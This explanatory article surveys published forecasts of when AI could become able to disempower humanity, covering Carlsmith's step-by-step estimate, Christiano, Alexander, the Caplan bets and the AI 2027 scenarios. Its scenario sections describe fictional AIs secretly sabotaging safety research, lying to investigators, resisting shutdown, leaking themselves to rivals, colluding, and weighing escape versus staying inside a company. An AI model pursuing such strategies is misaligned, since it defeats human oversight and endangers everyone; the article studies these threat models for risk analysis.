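# Published estimates of when AI could become capable of disempowering humanity

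## What exactly is being dated?

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will one day be able to take control of the world from people, whether or not they ever do. Since about 2020, individual researchers, scenario writers, survey teams, forecasting websites and government bodies have published estimates that bear on when AI might gain this ability. Most give either a year or the probability that an event will have happened by a given year. Forecasters differ greatly in which event they are dating, though the year gets most of the attention.

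News reports, and sometimes forecasters, confuse five events: the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI); the moment AI becomes capable of disempowering humanity; the point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent a takeover; the takeover itself; and human extinction. When a group of forecasters revised its dates for AGI and related milestones, the Guardian ran a headline about a delay to AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group collected that headline and several like it in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026).

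### Five events

AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, but forecasters set the threshold at different levels. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), counts a system as AGI once it could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), set a much higher bar, asking researchers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below and should plan for it, but once inside the mist they can't say at which step they entered. All these definitions concern skill, so a system could meet any of them while running on a company's servers and doing what its operators ask.

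AI systems are capable of disempowering humanity once they could take decisive control if they tried. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards alongside capability as conditions for a catastrophe that AI brings about on its own. Several of these depend on how much people have handed over to AI. The capability to disempower humanity could therefore arrive well after AGI, if companies and governments adopt AI slowly. It could also arrive before AGI, if a system that falls short of people in many ways excels at persuasion or another skill equally useful for gaining power.

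A takeover happens when AI systems gain control against human wishes. It requires motive as well as capability, so a forecaster can expect the capability within ten years and still think a takeover unlikely. Assuming companies' current level of effort on safety, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity would want to.

Arguing that AI could cause human extinction takes more than arguing that it could disempower humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live in material comfort but have no influence over the long-term course of civilization. They also point out that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so an account of extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, adds that AIs would bring about their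 own end too if they killed everyone before they could run the mines, power plants and chip factories themselves. Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and grow without any people, and notes that AIs might firmly control the world while still relying on humans for physical work. That period could be short or very long. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

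One forecaster can give very different probabilities for these events at the same date. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave the following chances for the end of 2026: 10% for near-full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that beats the world's leading expert in every field, 2.5% for self-sufficient AI, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. Cotra defined this loss of control as AIs operating outside anyone's control and able to withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy or recapture them. Even that is not quite a takeover, since such AIs might leave most of the world in human hands.

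### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date worth forecasting is the day people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which comes before the takeover itself. He made the argument in the context of career advice. If a plan takes eight years to produce results but events settle the outcome in year five, the plan fails, even if AI doesn't take over until year fifteen.

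In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has a superhuman AI agent that it still keeps confined, and nobody knows how to align it (give it goals its makers would endorse). Rivals will soon build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. They will deploy an unaligned system, which the developer can oppose only with another unaligned system. The conquest may take years, but by this point nobody can prevent it.

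In another example, no AI is superhuman, but weak and narrow AIs work throughout the economy, and capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. So much money depends on these AIs that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep AIs out of positions of power. In the remaining example, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo allowed for a variant in which the people worried about AI are the ones whose judgment or community has broken down.

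In scenarios involving weak AIs in the economy or persuasion tools, the point of no return arrives before AGI and possibly before any AI could seize control. Anyone who estimates the point of no return by adding a few years to a date for AGI is assuming that these scenarios won't happen.

A commenter on the essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, whether it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the essay had defined the point relative to a "we" that has some influence today and later loses most of it. This answers the objection but makes the dates harder to compare, because a small circle of safety researchers could run out of options years before the US government does. Two forecasters who agree entirely about the technology can still give different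 dates if they have different groups in mind.

The meaning of "point of no return" has also shifted. Astral Codex Ten defines it as the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. That definition is close to the capability to disempower, and Kokotajlo's confined agent would probably not meet it. In November 2020 Kokotajlo put about a 50% chance on the point of no return by 2030. The AI Futures Project later included that statement in its history of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, which blurs the distinction between the two milestones.

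There may be no such day. Kokotajlo's essay ends by cautioning that the loss of influence might take several years and may have begun years ago. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible gradual loss in which each decision to hand work to AI looks sensible because it saves time or money, but human managers slowly become unable to follow what the automated economy is doing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that writers disagree about the meaning of "loss of control", a phrase common in official reports. Some mean AIs that actively dominate people, while others include a slow decline in people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

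Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the power to revise the arrangement. They define the loss as permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. That moment could be hard to recognize even afterwards, so a date for gradual disempowerment depends heavily on where the forecaster sets the threshold.

### How forecasters state a date

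A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and reserves some for "never". Several years can therefore summarize the same forecast. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster puts the chance that the event has happened at 50%. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is the date by which that chance reaches 10%.

Here is an invented forecast for some AI milestone, as of December 2026.

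| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% |
| 2031 | 5% | 44% |
| 2032 | 4% | 48% |
| 2033 | 4% | 52% |
| 2034–2040 | 16% | 68% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | – |

The mode is 2028, because no single year has a higher chance. The 16% for 2034 to 2040 is spread over seven years. Yet this forecaster gives a 78% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of 2028. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2033, so the median is five years later than the mode. The median is later because the milestone cannot come earlier than now but could come almost arbitrarily late, and this long tail raises the median without changing the mode.

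Forethought reproduces Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and he thinks this is a better summary than "four years".

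The best-known date in the field, from the title of the scenario *AI 2027*, was a mode. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a one in five chance of moving at least that fast. Newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians and reported the whole difference as a change of mind.

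Forecasts also depend on how the question is phrased. "What is the chance by 2045?" and "By what year is the chance 50%?" are questions about the same probability distribution, but people answer them inconsistently. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. The researchers combined both sets of answers for their headline result, so the published year combines estimates that differ by a factor of two because of wording alone.

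Many dates are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The answers therefore leave out wars, bans and slow uptake, which a forecast of what will actually happen has to include. Suppose the table above holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the forecaster also sees a 30% chance that governments halt development and keep it halted through 2040. The chance of the milestone by the end of 2033 then falls from 52% to about 36% (0.7 × 52%), and the chance by the end of 2040 is about 48%. Without any change in the forecaster's view of the technology, the median moves from 2033 to the early 2040s.

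An author's final view can also differ from the output of their mathematical model. The AI Futures Project calls this final view an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts the model's result for whatever the model leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland's adjustments moved one milestone about a year and a half later than the model's date and another about a year and a half earlier.

Few published figures date the capability to disempower humanity directly. One that does is Ord's median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, which Ord repeated in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. That figure also requires AI to be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Cotra considered forecasting the takeover capability itself but found it "much more confusing" than self-sufficiency, partly because people disagree about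 what counts as a takeover. Most forecasters have dated AGI, automated AI research or another related event, so using their figures to date the capability requires an assumption about the time between the two.

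## What dates have individual researchers published?

In *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020), published soon after the essay that defined "point of no return", Kokotajlo gave "something like 50% chance" of reaching that point by 2030. Early that year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been roughly 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. The post gives no model or argument for the 50% figure because it is about how to act on that belief.

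Kokotajlo wanted to bet against people who disagreed with this view, but couldn't find a bet worth making. Winnings paid after the point of no return would be worth nothing, because money could no longer help reduce the risk. Payment in advance doesn't solve the problem. One reader suggested taking $100 now and returning $1,000 in 2035, and Kokotajlo replied that an ordinary low-interest loan would provide the same $100 for a repayment of about $130. Kokotajlo lacked knowledge and help, and so proposed a trade in behavior. Capable people with later dates would act on Kokotajlo's dates for five years, and Kokotajlo would then act on theirs.

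Kokotajlo also argued that people should act as if early dates were more likely than they are, because people have more influence over what happens if the early dates are right. A researcher who takes this advice might plan around 2028 while thinking 2035 more likely, so researchers' plans are poor evidence of which dates they believe.

### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed every step behind his personal estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He chose 2070 as the deadline because many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

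The calculation concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system has all of these properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
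- Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, for example what would happen if it stopped humans from turning it off.

The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the board, so it doesn't qualify as an APS system. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its words to advance its own objectives. An APS system doesn't have to be AGI, and it could consist of many smaller programs working together.

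Carlsmith then gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each step.

| What happens by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
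| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the future open to civilization | 95% | 5.1% |

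The fifth row gives about a 5% chance of a takeover by 2070. The first row comes closer to dating the capability to disempower humanity, but Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold. Any dangerous system would probably meet it, but so would some systems too weak to pose much of a threat, even in large numbers. The capability could therefore arrive later than the first APS systems.

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. At the third step, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers may need only a system that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. Tests would also reveal many faults before release, unless the system hid them. At the fifth step, a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina,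 is still far from the end of human control. Governments and companies could respond with recalls, laws and bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. However, if the damage gets that far, people will already have failed to heed smaller accidents.

Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable". Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results ranging from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the individual steps. Faster AI progress can explain only part of that increase, because even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, which would raise the first row to 100%, the final product would be only about 8%. At least one later step must also have become more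 likely, perhaps because earlier AI would leave less time to make it safe.

Some critics object to splitting the forecast into steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger from AI, has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which a forecaster makes almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Carlsmith acknowledged that people may not fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had happened, and may hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but conceded that someone used to thinking in six steps would tend to reproduce the old answer.

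Social pressures could bias published estimates in either direction. Carlsmith noted that most of the friends and colleagues consulted about the question had come to it because they were already worried. On the forum page *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter argued that published figures are biased low, because cautious authors publish a range and readers remember its lowest number. The commenter cited a 2017 summary by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that put the risk at between 1% and 10% over a century. Based on private correspondence that outsiders can't check, the commenter believed that over 80% of specialists privately thought the risk was higher than 10%.

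### Christiano's ten-year clock

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and then headed the Alignment Research Center, published estimates of how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems built by humans and a 7% chance of a later takeover by smarter systems built by those AIs.

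Other items on the list cover the ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete. If that happens in 2030, the period ends in 2040. Christiano estimated that, during those ten years, there is a 20% chance that most humans die and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way. His takeover estimate had no time limit, although he told a reader that almost all of that probability also fell within the ten years.

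Turning these figures into dates also requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy output of a star. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

If 40% is also the chance of powerful AI by 2040, then the chance that such AI arrives by 2040 and takes over by about 2050 is 40% of 22%, or roughly 9%. For arrival by 2030 and a takeover by about 2040, it is 15% of 22%, or about 3%. Christiano supplied only the inputs, and the multiplication has several weak points:

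- The milestones differ. Christiano thought AI might need a couple of years to get from doing most human jobs to being able to build a Dyson sphere, so powerful AI should come somewhat earlier than these dates.
- Multiplying assumes that AI arriving in 2030 is no more likely to take over than AI arriving in 2040, although people would have had ten fewer years to prepare for it.
- Christiano told Patel that the 40% was months old and that other guesses made during the interview implied about 60% by 2040, which would raise the 9% to 13%.
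- The 22% assumes that people make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. With no policy effort at all, Christiano's guess was about 50%, and the result would be 20%.

Christiano said 15% mostly because so little time remained before 2030. AI could be capable of building a Dyson sphere by then only if it was doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview. He saw no trend linking model size to useful work, and guessed that a model two generations beyond GPT-4 had a 50% chance of still being weaker than people in important ways. Even if it was capable enough, companies might need years to gather data and reorganize their work around it.

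Christiano advised readers to treat the numbers on the list as having half a significant figure, and said that his answer to the same question might be 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. These estimates are too imprecise for the calculation above to distinguish a 5% chance of takeover by 2050 from a 15% chance. But the calculation does show that a person can consider takeover a serious risk and still think it unlikely by any particular date in the next few decades.

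### Estimates since 2024

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, had estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades. When a BBC radio presenter asked in December 2024 whether he had changed that estimate, he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%," according to NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton godfather of AI warns technology could wipe out humanity* (2024). His reason was that people have never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves.

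Hinton's figure is the probability of extinction by around 2054, however the risk is distributed over that period. The risk could be steady at about half a percent a year, or it could be zero until 2045 and then jump suddenly. The figure also doesn't translate directly into a chance of AI takeover, partly because people could use AI to kill everyone without any AI taking control.

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research examined a prediction by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt took this to mean AI that could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote part of scientific research for almost any single company or laboratory, and perform the vast majority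 of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He gave such AI a 6% chance of existing by early 2027, but considered it plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

Greenblatt relied mainly on METR's measure of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In late 2025 the trend implied a horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and Greenblatt thought that fully automating engineering at an AI company would require a far longer one. He said in advance that if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as productive and usually completing tasks that take people weeks, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to 15% and move his median to the start of 2031. Progress only somewhat faster than he expected would also move him toward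 earlier dates, so the 6% is best read as his view in late 2025.

Ord's 2038 median is for AI that could overpower humanity. Greenblatt's definition of powerful AI also describes a capability, and he called such systems dangerous, but it doesn't require that they could overpower humanity. Cotra's 0.5% is the probability of an event, an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026.

In a June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander gave separate forecasts for the date of AGI and the time from AGI to the point of no return.

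| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| The point of no return follows within | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander called the second row a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine guesses about how fast AI will improve and how fast it will spread. The point of no return probably requires either AI that is well beyond human ability and widely used, or a still more powerful superintelligence that doesn't need to be as widely used. It could come sooner if AI became superhuman at persuasion first, and later if regulation kept AI out of most of the economy.

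Adding the median gap to the median AGI date gives 2044, but this is the overall median only if a later AGI date always comes with a longer gap. If the gap's length is independent of the AGI date, the late tails of both forecasts move the overall median to between 2055 and 2060. Alexander's own most likely scenario is earlier than either, with AGI in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s. A reader could therefore cite Alexander for any of three dates, which span roughly 20 years.

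Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point would want to eliminate humanity, close to Christiano's 22% for takeover. If the first such AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a tyrannical regime, a nuclear war or a partly misaligned AI. That brings the total to 44%, close to Christiano's 46% for irreversible damage of any kind. People often quote a single "probability of doom" for a forecaster, but in both these cases less than half of the larger figure covers the kind of outcome that a takeover date would describe.

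### The bet on 2030 and the case against naming a year

Yudkowsky has mostly declined to say when he expects AI to destroy humanity, but he has a public bet on it with Bryan Caplan, an economist who considers the fear fanciful. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, so he would win even if AI took over but left survivors there. He also wins if a person in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world.

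The odds are weaker evidence of the bettors' beliefs than they seem, because the value of the bet also depends on interest rates. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that. For someone able to borrow at 2% above inflation, the bet makes financial sense only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is at least 35%, but for someone who would otherwise pay 5.5%, it makes sense however small that chance is.

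In a comment below the announcement, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning. He hoped to exploit this pattern, rather than to make money, by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet therefore did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but that readers might still draw conclusions from what he had thought to ask of Caplan's luck. Survival until 2030 had felt like "the most I could reasonably ask".

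Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second bet with the same deadline. Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Because the bet runs for less than four years, its terms are much worse for the pessimist than in the first bet. At 2% interest above inflation, they make sense only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is at least about 46%, and even at 10% the chance must be nearly 30%. The sum is small enough that Colbourn may just have wanted to make a public statement. Colbourn had earlier accepted a €10,000 bet on extinction by the end of 2027, and said a deadline five years away would have been more comfortable.

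Caplan argues that people who took such fears seriously would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to do so. Kokotajlo's 2020 post contains part of an answer, since someone trying to prevent a catastrophe may have little use for extra money. Borrowers who plan to repay if they are wrong also can't spend everything they borrow. The lack of reckless borrowing is therefore weak evidence about what these people believe.

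Yudkowsky is reluctant to name years because, he argues, the end of a process can be easier to predict than its timing. One defender compared this to spaceflight, where people could work out from physics that a probe would one day be sent to the Moon without knowing when, or what rockets would be able to do five years later. Yudkowsky claims no special insight into year-to-year AI progress. The defender argued that if Yudkowsky thought he had such insight, he would have been publishing short-term forecasts since 2010 to prove it.

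Critics reply that Yudkowsky has implied dates anyway, through the bet with Caplan and a tweet about children not living to see kindergarten. Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost any question about the near future. He thought their views of AI differed so much that they should predict different things about the next few years, and that a bet on those predictions would show who was wrong while there was still time to learn from it.

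The comparison with the Moon is a good reason not to name a single year, but a weaker reason not to give probabilities, because someone who can't choose between 2030 and 2060 can still estimate the chance that the event happens before 2040. Anyone deciding between a two-year project and an eight-year one has to rely on an estimate like this, even if they don't state it.

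## What dates do written takeover scenarios give?

A written takeover scenario has to date every event, including those that forecasters rarely put a year on. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) starts in mid-2025 and describes AI automating AI research, gaining control of the world and killing everyone in 2030. It also has a happier ending, which branches off in October 2027.

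### The race ending

In the first ending, called the "race" ending, the leading American AI company and its government choose to keep racing China. The fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to help build the next.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply |
| August 2027 | AI can do all the intellectual work of AI research as well as the best human researchers |
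| November 2027 | AI is vastly better at AI research than any human |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task (superintelligence) |
| 2028 | AIs direct a military and industrial buildup in the US and China, and new factories are making a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | The US and China agree to a peace deal that their AIs have proposed |
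| Mid-2030 | AI kills all humans |

In the scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. Together they do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because research also depends on experiments and on judgment about which ones to run. By September, a successor called Agent-4 has raised the speedup to about fifty times, or roughly a year of progress every week. China has stolen an earlier model and is about two months behind.

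Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks, but rewarded honesty only where OpenBrain could check it. As a result, Agent-4 has goals of its own. It keeps working for OpenBrain rather than trying to escape, but secretly sabotages some of the safety research so that the next model will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Safety researchers find suggestive evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because stopping might give China the lead.

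The next model, Agent-5, gains power mostly by being useful. Officials who take its advice do well, so they consult it more and give it more freedom to act. AI 2027 notes that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each tell their own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones where AI-run factories can expand with little regulation. Under a 2029 deal, the two countries replace their AIs with a single jointly designed system, which is supposed to serve both nations but instead serves the two misaligned AIs. By 2030, the new system's factories and solar panels need the land where people live.

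### Why the killing comes so late

In AI 2027, the point of no return is December 2027, "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, two and a half years before the killing. At that date Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down if they tried, so the point of no return comes before the AI can count on winning an open fight. AI 2027 gives no exact date for when Agent-5 becomes capable of disempowering humanity, but it must be by late 2029, when everyone in the story knows that the AIs could easily overpower them. The chapter on 2030 is titled "Takeover", although by then AIs have been making most of the important decisions for about two years.

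Lifland explained the delay to AXRP in August 2026, saying that the AIs have little to lose by waiting after 2027. The main danger is that people take back control, and the AIs know this is very unlikely. They gain something by waiting until they are self-sufficient, in Cotra's sense. Astral Codex Ten had given the same reason for the 2030 date when the scenario came out. Each year of delay puts a few more galaxies permanently out of reach, which some people argue would make a superintelligence hurry, but Lifland considers that loss too small a share of the available resources to matter.

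But Lifland also said, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." He acknowledged that it might be odd for the AIs to be certain that humans won't regain control but uncertain that their own industry can support them.

The date of the killing also depends on how fast robots can build more robots, which the authors call hard to predict. They guess that a fully independent robot economy would at first double in size in about a year, or faster if it could trade with the human economy. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, while a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. If robot production doubled once a year from the end of 2028, it would not even triple by mid-2030. Yet in the story the robot economy has spread across large parts of the ocean by early 2030, so it must be doubling much faster than once a year. But AIs might be able to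 do without people long before their factories spread that far, and so could act earlier.

Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans after a takeover below 50%, and recalls that many of the team were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would slow the industrial buildup only slightly, so an AI that cared about humans even a tiny amount might do it. Astral Codex Ten gave about a one in five chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario. Combining that with even odds of extinction after a takeover gives at most a 10% chance of extinction by mid-2030. The true figure should be lower, because developers might succeed in aligning the AIs, or people might stop the AIs in time.

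### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate and brings in dozens of outside safety researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about their past work, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so researchers can see what it is planning. This model speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by that time. To protect the US lead, the government shuts down rival American AI projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

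In the slowdown ending, the researchers use what they learn to train models that share the goals they intended. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, so AI gains the ability to take over at about the same time in both. China's AI is still misaligned, and in July 2028 it secretly agrees to divide the resources of space with the stronger American AI, which gets the larger share. People survive and grow rich, but a committee of 10 to 20 members controls the American AI, and the scenario leaves open whether it ever gives up its power.

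The team doesn't recommend this course, and Lifland told AXRP that humanity survives partly through luck. They had tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't find a believable way for governments to hold back for that long.

### What a scenario predicts

The story kept 2027, roughly the year the team considered most likely, even though their medians were later. The reason was partly practical, since 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the project began, and Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team also published a model forecasting when AI will automate coding, but Lifland described it as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. They did not write the story to fit the model's results.

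AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Its authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They are more confident in the events up to the end of 2026, which largely extend existing trends in computing power and test scores, than in later ones. They think the progress they place in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow extreme, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031, and later events in the story would be delayed too. For the chapters after October 2027, they had to guess the strategy of systems smarter than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

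Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, just as each further step lowered the total in Carlsmith's estimate. Some details in *AI 2027* are very uncertain. Lifland recalled putting the probability that AIs would develop the particular goals it describes at perhaps 10% or 20%. The team tried to choose the most likely option for the broad outline, such as whether AI is misaligned and how far governments get involved, and then had to fill in the rest.

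Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce the most likely story. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event between mid-2025 and mid-2030 is about 84%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, but critics can point to any surprise as far-fetched.

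*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that supporters of scenarios think a concrete story forces critics to identify the steps they find implausible, while skeptics say that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The skeptics are right that the exact plot of *AI 2027* is implausible. Their objection has less force against the broader claim that AI could take over by about 2030, because a takeover could happen in many other ways. Estimating the chance of a takeover by then would mean adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen, which a single story can't do.

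In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. Rodriguez and Cox report, from an interview with Kokotajlo, that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The 2040 in its title therefore shouldn't count as a later takeover date.

### Other routes to a takeover

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) has a shorter schedule, as its title suggests. Lifland described it to AXRP from memory as a story in which an AI kills many people with a biological weapon and protects only the countries that agree to help it. Such an AI wouldn't need to wait for a robot economy, the main reason for the delay in *AI 2027*, because the surviving humans could do the physical work. However, it would have to defeat people who knew they were under attack, which Agent-5 avoids by keeping humans' trust.

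Lifland thinks an AI would usually do better to stay inside its company. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the ones still there. The more widely it spread, the more likely people would be to notice and unite against it. Staying also gives it a chance to influence the company and then the government. Lifland thinks the case for escaping is strongest for an AI that can't pass its goals on to its successor. It would soon lose its position anyway, so it might act early even if it would probably fail.

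Time pressure of this kind drives the plot of the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026), by Steven Veld. Veld made two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Commenting on the story, Kokotajlo admitted a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

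In Veld's version, Agent-4 becomes superhuman at AI research in September 2027. It expects OpenBrain to discover its true goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which allies with China's leading AI. The US president orders Agent-4's shutdown in late October. In November it publishes itself on the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it because they fear American dominance. By the end of that month the two allied AIs influence several armed forces, but they estimate their chance of taking over at 10%. Waiting would worsen their position, because a rival American AI that is loyal to humans has far more computing power and will soon overtake them.

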